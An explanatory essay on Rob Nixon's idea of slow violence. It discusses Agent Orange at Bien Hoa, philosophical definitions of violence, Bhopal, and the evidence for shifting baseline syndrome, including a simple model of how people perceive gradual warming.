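# Slow violence and why gradual, unspectacular harm is overlooked

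## What slow violence means and where the idea came from

Slow violence is harm that builds up gradually over time and space, with no dramatic event or obvious attacker. Rob Nixon, a literary scholar at Princeton, set out the idea in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), a study of environmental damage and of the writers who have campaigned against it. His examples include climate change, toxic waste, deforestation and the chemical or radioactive residue of wars. Nixon argues that newspapers, voters and governments respond to explosions and invasions but overlook injuries that take decades to appear.

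### Agent Orange at Bien Hoa

During the Vietnam War, US forces sprayed more than 71 million litres of herbicides over southern Vietnam. The best known, Agent Orange, was contaminated with TCDD, a highly poisonous dioxin. *Altered Sex Ratio at Birth with Maternal Exposure to Dioxins* puts TCDD's half-life in subsurface soil at 25 to 100 years. The contamination is worst around the former airbases, where crews spilled herbicide while loading it and dumped the leftovers. The dioxin washes from the soil into water, collects in the fat of fish and ducks, and reaches the people who eat them. Its concentration rises at each step up the food chain, a process known as biomagnification.

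Nixon's example is Bien Hoa, a city beside one of these bases. He reports that the environmental scientist Arnold Schecter found dioxin in residents' blood at 135 times the level in Hanoi, far north of the spraying. Nixon dates the study to 2002, but his endnote cites a 1995 paper, and he does not say whether 135 is an average or a peak. *Missing in Action* (2001), a press report in Mother Jones, supports the broad finding. It says Schecter's team tested 20 people living near the base and found raised levels of the dioxin TCDD in 19 of them. A group this small, all from beside a contaminated site, cannot represent southern Vietnam as a whole. Schecter was distressed that some of the children tested, born long after the spraying ended, had very high levels.

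Researchers have since followed children born roughly four decades after the spraying, recruiting mothers and newborns in Da Nang in 2008–2009 and in Bien Hoa in 2012 and 2015. Pham-The, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Associations Between Neurological Diseases and Dioxin Exposure Originating from Agent Orange*, report that breast milk near the two bases contained three to four times as much TCDD as milk from unsprayed areas. Children with higher exposure showed more autistic traits at age three. At eight, the more exposed girls showed more signs of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the more exposed boys had more trouble reading. These findings are associations, drawn largely from the team's own cohorts, and the team acknowledges that some results are inconsistent.

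The evidence on birth defects is harder to interpret. *Environmental risk factors of pregnancy outcomes* summarises an analysis by Ngo and colleagues that pooled 22 studies. The risk among exposed families was 1.95 times that of unexposed ones (3.0 times in the Vietnamese studies and 1.29 times among foreign veterans). But the results varied widely, and their pattern suggested that small studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. In *Veterans and Agent Orange* (2018), the National Academies judged the evidence inadequate to decide whether exposure causes birth defects or later disease in veterans' children. It is therefore well established that people born long after the war have been exposed, but not how much illness this has caused. Because a child may fall ill decades after the spraying, when many other influences could have played a part, the illness is easy to leave out of any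 count of the harm.

A *New York Times* editorial of 23 March 2003 put the number of people the United States "killed and helped kill" in Vietnam at 1.5 million or more, "during our dozen years there". Nixon objects that the last five words exclude everyone who died of the war afterwards. He puts those later deaths in the hundreds of thousands without citing a source, but his objection holds whatever the number is. He adds that the way people remember one war shapes the casualties they expect from the next, and the editorial appeared in the first week of the invasion of Iraq. In 2001 a State Department official told *Mother Jones* that the United States and Vietnam had settled all claims from the war in 1995, but in the same article Schecter called the contamination "a current public health crisis".

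### The definition and its conditions

Nixon defines slow violence by six distinct conditions. It is violence "that occurs gradually and out of sight". Its destruction is delayed and "dispersed across time and space". It is attritional, meaning it wears its victims down, and people typically do not view it as violence.

| Condition | In the Agent Orange case | What the condition describes |
|---|---|---|
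| Gradual | Dioxin builds up in soil, animals and people over years | The harm |
| Delayed | Illness appears years or a generation after the spraying | The harm |
| Dispersed | Casualties occur across decades and across a whole region | The harm |
| Attritional | Repeated small exposures do the damage, with no decisive blow | The harm |
| Out of sight | Nobody can see the chemical; people far away do not see the sick | The harm and the observers |
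| Not viewed as violence | Histories of the war stop when the fighting stops | The observers |

The phrase "out of sight" is awkward because it covers both harm that nobody can see and harm that only some people fail to see. Dioxin in a fish is invisible to everybody, but a disabled child is visible to its parents even if an American newspaper reader does not see the child. The geographer Thom Davies later turned this point into a criticism by asking to whom such harm is out of sight.

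Some of Nixon's own examples don't meet all six conditions. He counts unexploded landmines, which are delayed and dispersed but go off in an instant. He also counts domestic abuse in which one person withholds food, medicine or company from another over a long period, which can happen inside a single house. The conditions work better as features that often occur together than as requirements for every case. Nixon also says that such harm is often exponential, which fits poorly with the word "slow". When land degrades a little each year, people can eventually start fighting over what remains, and the damage then comes quickly.

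Nixon's definition depends partly on the harm and partly on how people see it. If historians began to count dioxin deaths as war deaths, the harm would no longer meet one of his conditions, even though the dioxin would do the same damage. A neutral term for the damage alone is therefore useful. *Slow harm* is damage that accumulates gradually, whether or not anyone calls it violence. *Slow violence* is Nixon's narrower term for slow harm that is delayed, dispersed, attritional and usually not seen as violence.

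Calling a slow harm violence is a further and disputed step, which Nixon took deliberately. In an interview with Social Text (2011), he described redefining violence as "a critical first step". He said that people who fire depleted-uranium weapons or dump toxic electronic waste can deny responsibility for the deaths because what they do does not look like "real" violence. The word is meant to remind people that someone caused the harm.

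### Carson and Galtung

Nixon traces the problem to Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) warned a wide public about the pesticide DDT. Carson wrote about poisons that drift from where people spray them and concentrate in the food chain, and she called the result "death by indirection". She also found the threat hard to describe, and Nixon quotes her calling it "a shadow that is no less ominous because it is formless and obscure". The journalist Eric Sevareid, reviewing the book, wrote of "unplotted" dangers. Nixon takes the word literally, to mean that a danger of this kind has no plot and a writer must find one for it.

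Nixon compares Carson with Frantz Fanon, the theorist of anticolonial revolt, to show how new her thinking was. In *The Wretched of the Earth*, published a year before *Silent Spring*, Fanon had approvingly compared the struggle against colonial rule to a spray gun full of DDT. He describes violence as a fight between two sides, with bayonets and bullets, that ends when one side wins. His account leaves out the harm from chemicals that stay in the soil after independence.

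The idea also draws on the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who in a 1969 article distinguished personal violence from what he called indirect or structural violence, which is avoidable harm that social arrangements cause without an identifiable attacker. Nixon illustrates structural violence with racism and the unequal sickness that results when a health system treats care as a commodity. Like Galtung, he wants to widen what counts as violence and is interested in agents who stay hidden.

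Nixon adds time and change to Galtung's theory of structural violence. He quotes Galtung's remark that structural violence is "the tranquil waters" and complains that the theory makes such violence static. In slow violence, conditions change from year to year, and the passing of time separates an injury from its cause.

Two cases show how structural violence differs from slow violence. If the same number of poor patients die needlessly every year under some health system, that is structural violence, but it isn't changing. Agent Orange is nearly the opposite. An identifiable air force sprayed it, and the passing decades weakened the link between the sprayers and the sick. Nixon says that slow violence can include forms of structural violence and has "a wider descriptive range", but judging by these two cases, neither idea contains the other. They overlap where an unjust arrangement also makes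 things steadily worse. Nixon's charge that Galtung's theory is static rests on a single quoted sentence from a 25-page article, and he grants in a note that Galtung later complicated the theory.

### Nixon's three claims

Nixon mainly argues that slow harm poses a *representational problem*, because it is difficult to turn into stories, images or figures that hold attention and prompt action. Burning towers and tsunamis grip people at once, while slow disasters, in his phrase, "star nobody". He compares two cases of oil pollution. In 2010 the blowout at the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven people, and an underwater camera let the public watch the oil pour out. In the Niger Delta, by Nixon's figures, 546 million gallons had leaked over five decades, about as much each year as the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled in its wreck. The delta had no single explosion and no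 camera, and it got far less attention. Nixon observes that the mainstream press also cut back its Gulf reporting when BP sealed the well, although toxins were only beginning to move up the food chain.

The comparison only partly supports Nixon's argument. Nigeria is far from American readers, and Nixon says that race and foreignness also played a role, so we can't use the two cases to separate the effect of slowness from the effect of distance. The drop in coverage after BP closed the well is better evidence because the place and the audience stayed the same.

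Some people also profit when the problem goes unsolved. When effects are late and uncertain, a company can pay to create more uncertainty. Nixon quotes the line "Doubt is our product" from a memo by the tobacco firm Brown and Williamson, and argues that oil and coal interests used the same method against climate science. On this account, a slow harm can stay obscure both because people are bad at perceiving it and because somebody is working to keep it obscure.

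Nixon also argues that the poor are the main casualties of slow violence. They live where others put the waste, the dams and the mines, and they have the least access to the press. Scientists are also least likely to study them for long, so their injuries often go unexplained as well as unreported. Nixon insists that the poor are more than victims. The "environmentalism of the poor" in his title refers to movements of people defending the land and water they live on. The economist Joan Martinez-Alier had already used the phrase for a book. Nixon supports his claim that the poor suffer most with cases from Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, but he does not measure how much harm different groups bear.

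Finally, Nixon claims that writer-activists can help, meaning authors who join or start campaigns, such as Ken Saro-Wiwa in the Niger Delta, Wangari Maathai in Kenya and Arundhati Roy in India. Imaginative writing can give shape to threats that are too small, too large, too distant or too slow for the senses to detect. For example, Indra Sinha's novel *Animal's People* (2007) draws on the 1984 gas disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands. Sinha gives the explosion a minor part and focuses on the long poisoning that followed. Nixon says he does not want to glamorise the writer's role. His readings show how a book can make slow harm vivid, but not how often such books have changed what a government or company did.

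### Distance and invisibility in the Summers memo

The book opens with a confidential World Bank memo of 12 December 1991, which Nixon attributes to the economist Lawrence Summers, then a senior official there. In the extract Nixon prints, the memo calls the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable" and describes African countries as "vastly under polluted". It also asks whether the Bank should encourage dirty industries to move to the least developed countries. After the memo leaked, Summers said the passage was ironic. Nixon treats it as a serious proposal, but the passage illustrates the reasoning clearly either way.

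According to Nixon, the scheme would save rich countries money and quiet their own environmentalists, who were campaigning against dumps and effluent that they found ugly as well as unhealthy. It would quiet them only if the waste went somewhere they would not look.

Distance alone would not have hidden the harm. Nixon points out that if the memo had proposed invading Africa with weapons of mass destruction, people would have recognised this as violence at once, however far away it was. Slowness alone would probably not have hidden the harm either, because a poison that takes twenty years to act in Los Angeles affects people who have doctors, lawyers and a local press. When a harm is both slow and distant, the victims fall ill in a place the beneficiaries never see, after everyone has forgotten the shipment.

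Critics of globalisation have long written about geographical outsourcing, in which rich countries send their pollution abroad. Nixon later told Social Text that he wanted to add "temporal outsourcing", which passes the damage to people not yet born. Campaigners often ask what world we want our grandchildren to inherit. Nixon thinks this question hides how often the damage will fall on someone else's grandchildren, in another country.

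### From harm to response

Several things have to happen before anyone deals with a slow harm. Somebody must notice that conditions have changed, and others must believe them. Journalists must find a way to report a process that has no single event. Politicians must take up the issue and keep working on it beyond one election. Nixon holds that the response to slow violence tends to fail at each of these steps. He is a literary scholar who argues from texts and cases, and testing his claim is a task for psychology, journalism studies and political science.

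The response at Bien Hoa came late and indirectly. In 2001 Congress authorised money for research into the health effects of Agent Orange in Vietnam for the first time, providing $850,000. American veterans had pushed for the research, hoping that findings in Vietnam would help sick American soldiers. Almost at once a diplomatic dispute arose over the money, because Vietnam wanted any research deal to include aid for the victims. The clean-up of the airbase began in 2019. In September 2026 the United States raised its contribution from $300 million to about $430 million, according to Viet Nam News' *US adds hundreds of millions of dollars to help Việt Nam* (2026). The project had by then cleaned about 41 hectares, and it is due to finish in 2031, sixty years after the heavy use of Agent Orange at the base.

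## Whether harm without an attack counts as violence

Nixon calls the dioxin at Bien Hoa violence, although nobody attacked the people who now carry it in their blood. Philosophers disagree about whether this use of the word is correct. In *Two Concepts of Violence* (2005), the political theorist Vittorio Bufacchi sorts their definitions into narrow ones, which treat violence as an intentional act of excessive or destructive force, and wide ones, which treat it as a violation of rights. Under a narrow definition, pollution is usually some other wrong, such as negligence, but under a wide one it can be violence even if nobody meant to hurt anyone.

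The argument for calling slow harm violence runs as follows:

1. Violence is wrong chiefly because of what it does to its victims.
2. Slow harm can do the same things to people, including injuring and killing them.
3. It makes no moral difference whether an injury arrives quickly or slowly, or by a direct or an indirect route.
4. Therefore serious slow harm that people could have avoided is violence.

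The philosopher John Harris defended something close to this in a 1980 book. *The Concept of Violence in International Theory* (Finlay, 2017) sets out his argument and tries to answer it. The argument has a gap, because two wrongs can be equally bad without being the same kind of wrong. A burglar and a dishonest accountant may cost a family the same savings, but that doesn't make the accountant a burglar. Harris must also assume that acts with the same moral character belong in the same category, and much of the dispute is about that assumption.

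### What is wrong with violence

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady defends a narrow definition of violence. His encyclopedia entry *Violence* (1998) starts from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which describes violence as the use of physical force to injure people or damage property. He adds psychological force when its effects are immediate and overwhelming, as when a parent humiliates a child to the point of collapse. Coady accepts that people also fear disease, accidents and injustice, but he thinks the fear of violence is distinct because the damage is "specifically directed against us" and is meant to be immediate and dramatic.

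If Coady is right, violence is wrong partly because the victim has to deal with an enemy as well as an injury. But this supports only the half of his definition that concerns intent. Being a target is frightening because somebody intends the harm, and a person can intend slow harm as easily as fast harm.

Hardly anyone disputes that slow harm can injure and kill, but showing that it did so in a particular case is much harder, as the uncertain evidence on birth defects in Vietnam illustrates. A doctor can usually tell that a bullet caused a wound, but usually can't tell which chemical caused a tumour. People who call a particular case of pollution violent may therefore be making that accusation before anyone has shown that the pollution caused an injury.

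### Speed and directness

Harris argues that violence doesn't have to look violent. During the Troubles in Northern Ireland, children in Belfast hung cheese wire between two lampposts to injure soldiers riding past on vehicles. They could tie the wire at leisure and without force, but Harris considers this clearly an act of violence. *What is Violence?*, a chapter in a book on women and violence, gives two more of his examples, in which rebels poison a water supply or lock residents in their homes and leave them to starve. A group that switched from guns to these methods would be just as alarming.

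Such cases are awkward for Coady, who accepted in a 2008 book that his definition of violence excludes murder by slow poisoning. A definition that counts a punch as violence but not a murder by poison is probably flawed.

Finlay tries to repair the narrow definition by dropping the requirement of speed. For him, a violent agent intends both to inflict destructive harm and to do it by a method that stops victims from escaping or defending themselves. Harm is destructive when the attacker's gain is not simply the victim's loss, which excludes ordinary theft. Finlay calls the time in which a victim could react the "response window". A fast punch shortens it, a gun shortens it further, and a secret poison closes it before the victim notices anything wrong. Suddenness matters only as one way of leaving the victim defenceless. A siege can do the same over months, and Finlay counts it as violence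 if the besiegers intend to starve people who cannot resist.

The claim that speed and directness make no moral difference holds up fairly well, even against Finlay, a philosopher who wants to define violence narrowly. He distinguishes pollution from poisoning on the grounds that the polluter does not mean to hurt anyone.

### Intention, foresight and avoidability

The political theorist Hannah Arendt also makes purpose central. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), she describes violence as instrumental, meaning that people use implements to multiply their strength in pursuit of some further end. A company that lets solvent run into a river is not using the solvent on anyone, because the neighbours' illness does not help the managers reach their goal.

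Bufacchi thinks that foreseeable harm counts as violence even if nobody intends it. His main example is a nineteenth-century case in which Irish rebels called Fenians dynamited a prison wall to free two comrades and killed people living nearby. The bombers did not want those deaths, but Bufacchi considers this violence because the deaths were foreseeable and therefore avoidable. Finlay replies that blowing up the wall was already an act of violence, and that the neighbours died as a result of it, although the bombers did not commit an act of violence against them. He contrasts this with rescuers who dynamite a cave to free trapped explorers, knowing that the blast will destroy someone's house. The owners suffer a foreseeable loss, but few people would say that the rescuers did violence to them.

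Finlay's distinction applies to Agent Orange. American forces sprayed herbicides to remove forest cover and destroy crops. Destroying an enemy's food in wartime is violence on most definitions, so a child who later absorbs dioxin from the herbicides has suffered as a result of violence, even if nobody committed violence against that child. Nixon could accept this and still object to the *New York Times* editorial, because deaths that result from an act of war belong in the war's toll whether or not anyone intended them.

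Peacetime pollution is harder to classify because there is often no original attack. Suppose two factories release the same chemical and make the same number of neighbours ill. The managers of one have read studies showing the danger, while the managers of the other had no way to learn of it. Harris's definition covers anyone who "knows (or ought reasonably to have known)" that the injury would follow, so only the managers who read the studies commit violence. Finlay would probably call those managers reckless rather than violent, as he does the Libyan rebels who caused casualties in Tripoli in 2011 by firing into the air to celebrate victory.

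The word "reckless" fits less well as the managers learn more. If they have estimated the deaths and carry on, they are trading lives for money. If they also hide the studies, they take away the neighbours' chance to move or to sue, which nearly meets Finlay's requirement that the attacker leave the victim without a defence. Only the wish to harm is missing. The Summers memo follows similar reasoning. Ben Shread-Hewitt points out in the essay *Slow Violence* that the memo's author knew the waste was harmful. He adds that when the law does punish polluters, it is for negligent industrial practices and not for putting carcinogens into people's bodies.

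In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Galtung (1969) defines violence as whatever keeps people's actual condition below the one they could have reached with the knowledge and resources of the time, whether or not anyone intended it. He would hesitate to call a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century violence, because it might have been unavoidable. The same death today is violence, because doctors could have prevented it. By this test, harm from a factory is not violence if nobody could have known of the danger, but it is if one company knew and kept that knowledge to itself.

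Galtung argues that an ethics aimed at intended violence risks "catching the small fry and letting the big fish loose". He also accepts an odd result of his test. If scientists discover a cure and governments are slow to distribute it, violence increases even though nobody's health has got worse.

The table compares four of these definitions. Most of the answers apply a definition to a case that its author did not discuss.

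| Case | Coady | Finlay | Harris | Galtung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret poisoner kills someone over several years | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managers know that their factory's waste is killing neighbours | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody could have known that the waste was dangerous | No | No | No | No |
| Millions of drivers each add a negligible share to a serious harm | No | No | Unclear | Yes, if avoidable |
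| The sea wears away a coast that nobody could protect | No | No | No | No |
| The sea wears away a coast that officials could protect but knowingly do not | No | No | Yes, if people suffer serious harm | Yes |

### Absent, hidden and shared responsibility

People say that a slow harm has no perpetrator in several different situations, and in some of them nobody is responsible. Waves and rivers wear away land without human help, and a family that loses a field this way has suffered slow harm but not slow violence. Somebody still has to check that the cause is natural. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, Nixon quotes the earth scientist Jill Schneiderman's remark that environmental degradation may "masquerade as inevitable". For example, a beach may be shrinking because a dam upstream holds back the sand that used to replenish it.

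In other cases somebody is responsible but nobody has found out who. A company may have buried drums of waste decades ago and since closed down. The person responsible may also have used someone else to do the harm. In *Violence and Political Theory*, Frazer and Hutchings distinguish structural violence from indirect violence, in which the true agent manipulated the attacker or created the conditions for the attack. If people blame "the system" for what a hidden culprit did, they are less likely to look for the culprit.

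With climate change, we know roughly who the emitters are, but there are billions of them. One car journey makes no detectable difference to the climate. If an act is violent only when it injures someone, no single journey is violent, and a very large injury seems to come from acts that injure nobody.

The philosopher Derek Parfit answered reasoning of this kind in 1984 with an imagined case. A thousand torturers each press a button that raises every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel, and together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Unlike the torturers, drivers don't want anyone to suffer, and many have no other way to get to work. They seem to share in causing a serious harm and to have some duty to reduce it, but it seems strange to say that each of them commits violence. The shares are also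 very unequal, since a government that sets energy policy for a whole country has more than a negligible effect.

Arendt objected when white liberals in 1960s America responded to black anger by declaring that everyone was guilty. "Where all are guilty, however, no one is," she wrote. She thought such confessions protected the actual culprits. In the same essay, she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody." She condemned it without calling it violence, judging it the most tyrannical form of government because nobody is left to answer for what it does.

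### Bhopal and the division between slow and fast

The Bhopal disaster combined a sudden event with slow harm. On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas used in making pesticides, escaped from the Union Carbide plant and killed thousands of people. Many survivors had lasting damage to their lungs and eyes. Separately, the factory had dumped chemical waste for years before the leak, and contaminants from that waste reached the groundwater that people nearby drank.

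Narrow definitions of violence may exclude the leak, even though it was sudden and deadly. Union Carbide has maintained that a worker sabotaged the plant by putting water into a storage tank. Others blame poor maintenance and safety equipment that was out of service. If they are right, the leak was due to negligence, and neither the leak nor the contamination of the wells was an act of violence on Coady's or Finlay's definition. Harris's definition could cover both if the managers should have known what would happen.

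After the Bhopal gas leak, Indian prosecutors first accused company officials of culpable homicide, arguing that they had known deaths were likely. The Supreme Court reduced the charge to causing death by negligence in 1996, and a court in Bhopal convicted former executives of the Indian subsidiary on that charge in 2010. The legal question was what the accused had known, so the speed of the gas did not matter.

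The geographers Jenna Christian and Lorraine Dowler object to dividing slow violence from fast violence. They argue, as Cahill and Pain (2019) report in *Representing Slow Violence and Resistance*, that Nixon risks treating the two as materially different. Christian and Dowler also point out that feminist and antiracist scholars had already analysed how past violence shapes the present.

Cahill and Pain give an example from Bangladesh, where researchers found that cyclones and violence against women both occurred as dramatic events and as long-term conditions. A beating may last a few minutes, but a woman who expects another one can live in fear for years. Cahill and Pain suggest the alternative term "latency" for violence that seems dormant and then becomes visible from time to time.

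Bhopal supports this criticism. If poor maintenance caused the leak, then a slow process led to a sudden one, and years of illness followed. "Slow" and "fast" describe phases of a harm better than separate kinds of harm. The distinction is still useful because people respond differently to different phases. The gas cloud made headlines around the world, but the contaminated wells never got that much coverage.

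### Stretching the word

Coady also has practical objections to a wide definition. Most people use "violence" for beatings and torture, and he thinks applying the word to unfair taxes or discriminatory housing policies confuses them. He also thinks the wide definition encourages reformers to believe that all social evils are one problem with one solution. He notes that better gun laws might reduce shootings in the United States without changing the level of poverty.

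Thom Davies, who uses the term slow violence himself, warns in *Slow violence and toxic geographies* (2019) that if scholars stretch the concept of violence too far, everything becomes violence and the word loses its force. He lists sixteen types that scholars had already named, including "symbolic", "banal" and "infrastructural" violence. Even Galtung sometimes wrote "social injustice" instead of structural violence, so as not to "overwork the word".

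Davies nevertheless keeps the term. He argues that what a society calls violence reflects what it values, and that people have rarely called environmental damage violent because they give the environment a low status. He sees calling it slow violence as a political attempt to change that. *What is Violence?* adds a reason to distrust narrow definitions. If only forceful acts count as violence, people who want to harm others can switch to methods that don't look violent. The chapter's example is economic sanctions, which governments present as stopping short of violence although they can cause comparable suffering.

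Calling gradual harm "violence" is a political act, but it is not always wise. Davies himself says that the word suggests intent. A campaigner who uses it about a factory may therefore seem to accuse the managers of wanting people to fall ill, which is usually false. The managers can then deny the accusation without discussing the illness. Galtung avoided the word "exploitation" partly because he thought it led to unfounded accusations of intent. Whether the attention that "violence" attracts outweighs the credibility it loses depends on how audiences react, so a definition cannot settle the question.

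### What depends on the label

Calling a harm violence affects who has to justify themselves. *Why is Violence Bad?* (Bufacchi, 2007) argues that the perpetrator must justify an act of violence, and that the act is wrong only if the justification is missing or inadequate. Someone who fights off a rapist, for example, uses violence and does nothing wrong. If a factory's emissions count as violence, its owners have to show why the emissions are acceptable. Otherwise, residents tend to have to show what is wrong with the emissions.

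Calling slow harm violence may also lead some people to conclude that its victims may use force in self-defence. Finlay notes that the Red Army Faction, a West German militant group, used the idea of structural violence to justify attacks on bankers. Galtung rejected this conclusion. Arendt's essay offers a reason for caution, because she thought violence became harder to justify the further its goal lay in the future. Self-defence is a persuasive justification when the danger is present and force will stop it, but attacking a banker does not immediately stop a slow harm.

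Many other questions do not depend on the label, including how many people fall ill and whether a clean-up would help them. A court can hold a polluter liable for negligence without using the word "violence", although the victims still have to prove what caused their illness. People can also owe help or compensation for harm they never intended. The label also does not explain why slow harm goes unnoticed. Residents who have grown used to a polluted river may overlook further decline whether or not philosophers call the pollution violence.

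## How gradual decline comes to seem normal

People judge a river against their idea of a normal river, and that idea can change along with the river. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that scientists in his field treat the stocks they found at the start of their careers as the natural state and measure later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and the smaller stocks become the new standard. *Shifting baseline syndrome* is this decline in what each generation considers normal for the environment. The psychologist Peter Kahn describes the same process among the general public in *Environmental Generational Amnesia* (2026), with people treating the environment they knew as children as normal.

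For a 2016 talk, *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, Pauly used photographs of anglers with their catch at Key West, Florida, in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The trophy fish get much smaller over those fifty years. Pauly captioned the 1980s picture "They are still happy and proud". Anglers who never saw the 1956 catch have no reason to be disappointed with their own.

*Creeping normalcy* is the acceptance of a large change because it came in steps too small to provoke objection. It can happen within one lifetime. The geographer Jared Diamond, who credits the term to politicians, explains in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* that large ups and downs obscure a slow trend, while people's standard for what is normal slips a little each year. One of his examples is the medieval Greenlanders, who had trouble recognising that their climate was getting colder.

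Year-to-year variation can hide a gradual trend. Suppose a place warms by 0.04 °C a year, while its annual temperature also varies at random around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Each year then has about a 48% chance of being cooler than the year before, so comparing consecutive years is hardly better than tossing a coin for detecting the warming. Over a gap of thirty years, the chance that the later year is cooler falls to about 5%.

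Random variation of this kind can mislead even a person with a perfect memory, while a shifting baseline can mislead people even when the trend is smooth, because they are comparing the present with the wrong baseline. Diamond also distinguishes creeping normalcy from problems that nobody could have perceived at the time. The first farmers on the Pacific island of Mangareva could not see that their soil was running out of nutrients, just as nobody at Bien Hoa could see dioxin in a fish.

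### Forgetting, overlooking and misremembering

*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), by Sarah Papworth and colleagues, distinguishes two forms of the syndrome. In *generational amnesia*, younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In *personal amnesia*, people who lived through a change forget it and believe things were always as they are now. Suppose a fishing village's catch has halved in forty years. A twenty-year-old who thinks today's catch is normal shows generational amnesia, while a sixty-year-old who believes the catch was never bigger shows personal amnesia.

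Two other errors, *change blindness* and *memory illusion*, are easy to confuse with these. Change blindness means failing to notice a change even when it happens in plain view. A fisher might see the catch every day and not notice that one species has stopped appearing. In a memory illusion, people remember a change that never happened. For example, the sixty-year-old might remember fuller nets even though the village's catches have stayed the same.

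Because of memory illusions, an opinion survey alone cannot establish shifting baseline syndrome. Older fishers who say that catches used to be bigger may be right or may be nostalgic, and their answers look the same either way. Papworth and colleagues therefore require that the environment has really changed and that the changes people report agree with the biological data. If both conditions hold, a difference between what older and younger people report is evidence of generational amnesia.

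### What older and younger people report

The largest collection of evidence is Soga and Gaston's 2024 review, *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*. It covers 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages, or with different amounts of experience, saw their environment. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 13 gave unclear results. Older people held higher baselines in 55 of the other 64 (86%), meaning that they described a richer past or saw more deterioration. Younger people held higher baselines in the remaining nine.

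Soga and Gaston reached this figure by vote counting, with each measure counted once regardless of how many people took part, how big the gap was, or whether it was statistically significant. This method can show which direction the gap usually runs, but not how large it is. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest, while some other studies found almost no difference between the ages. The studies were of moderate quality, averaging 2.0 on a five-point scale. Soga and Gaston also warn that fisheries researchers who found no gap may not have published their results.

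The pattern is stronger for fish and other natural resources than for climate. Older people held higher baselines in 22 of the 23 classifiable measures of resource depletion, compared with 24 of 31 for climate change. Another 11 climate measures were unclear.

Most of the studies lacked detailed historical records, so they cannot meet Papworth's second condition. Soga and Gaston doubt that memory illusions explain much of the result, since nearly all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. But some studies asked people how much their surroundings had changed. A sixty-year-old has lived through more change than a twenty-year-old, so their answers could differ even if both were accurate. All the studies also surveyed people at a single point in time, so none measured how a baseline changed over time.

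For *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey and colleagues asked 330 people about long-term changes in ten British bird species and compared the answers with bird survey data. Older people's answers matched the data significantly better than younger people's did, which is hard to explain as nostalgia. Older people also saw a greater need to protect three of the declining species. The gap may be smaller among people who work with records. Among 44 professionals and volunteers interviewed who monitor and manage birds in England, newcomers and veterans did not differ significantly in how many birds they thought there were or ought to be.

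A Brazilian study shows how large the gap can be and how hard it is to interpret. For *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* (2014), Bender, Machado and colleagues interviewed 214 fishers in Arraial do Cabo, on the coast of Rio de Janeiro state. Among those who fished with hook and line, veterans of more than thirty years named an average of 10.5 overexploited species, compared with 2.0 among beginners. The line fishers reported that a good day's catch of bluefish had fallen from about 1,200 kg in the 1960s to about 370 kg. Sixteen years of landing data also showed a decline.

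The beginners may have named fewer species as overfished because they thought the sea was healthier than it was. But they had also had less time to learn which species lived there, so they may have known fewer to name. About 83% of all the fishers said that fish had become scarcer, but the beginners seem to have underestimated by how much.

### How quickly people get used to the weather

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) suggests that people's baseline for normal weather can shift in a few years. The researchers collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets that mentioned the weather in each county each week and treated the count as a measure of how remarkable people found the temperature.

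Moore and colleagues compared how much people commented on the weather in places with different recent histories. For example, one county might be having its first week 3 °C below the 1980s average for that time of year, while another has had the same week just as cold for several years running. Such cold drew extra comment at first but none after more than five years in a row, whereas people judging it against the long-term climate would have kept commenting. People's baseline was the weather of two to eight years earlier, and the years from two to four back counted most. Comment on hot, humid weather faded even faster, although the estimates were less precise.

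Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped talking about the cold because they had bought better coats and no longer minded it. They measured the balance of positive and negative language in tweets that did not mention the weather. People's mood was worse during unusual cold and during humid heat, and the same was true after five to ten years of repeated exposure, when the weather no longer surprised them.

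The study measured what people said, which may differ from what they believed. Someone may know that summers have become hotter but find the subject too stale to tweet about. Moore and colleagues did find that belief in climate change across counties was related to how recent temperatures compared with the shifting baseline, even after they allowed for longer-term warming, but they describe this as an initial result. They also note that they studied only average temperatures, and that people may find storms, floods and wildfires harder to get used to.

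### The lag rule

If people judge the present against a moving average of the recent past, a simple rule follows for any steady trend. Let the temperature in year *t* be

T(t) = a + bt

where *a* is the starting temperature and *b* is the yearly change. People compare this with a baseline, which is a weighted average of the temperatures *k* years earlier:

B(t) = Σ wₖ T(t − k), with the weights wₖ adding up to 1

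Moore and colleagues model the baseline in this way, with *k* running from two to eight. The temperature *k* years ago was lower than today's by *bk*, so the change that people perceive is

T(t) − B(t) = b × Σ k wₖ = b × L

where *L* is the average lag, meaning how far back the remembered years lie on average. Perceived change therefore equals the yearly change times the average lag. The starting temperature and the number of years since the trend began have both dropped out, so people perceive the same small change however long the warming goes on.

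Suppose a place warms by 0.04 °C a year and people compare each year's temperature with the average from two to eight years earlier. The average lag is five years, so they notice a change of 0.2 °C. After 75 years the place has warmed by 3 °C, but they still notice a change of only 0.2 °C. This figure is probably a little high, because people in the study gave more weight to the more recent years.

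The rule also covers generational amnesia, but with a much longer lag. The table applies the rule to the same place after 75 years and 3 °C of warming.

| What someone compares the present with | Average lag | Change they notice |
|---|---|---|
| The weather of the past two to eight years | 5 years | 0.2 °C |
| The weather at age 10, for someone aged 20 | 10 years | 0.4 °C |
| The weather at age 10, for someone aged 60 | 50 years | 2.0 °C |
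| A thermometer record that began with the warming | 75 years | 3.0 °C |

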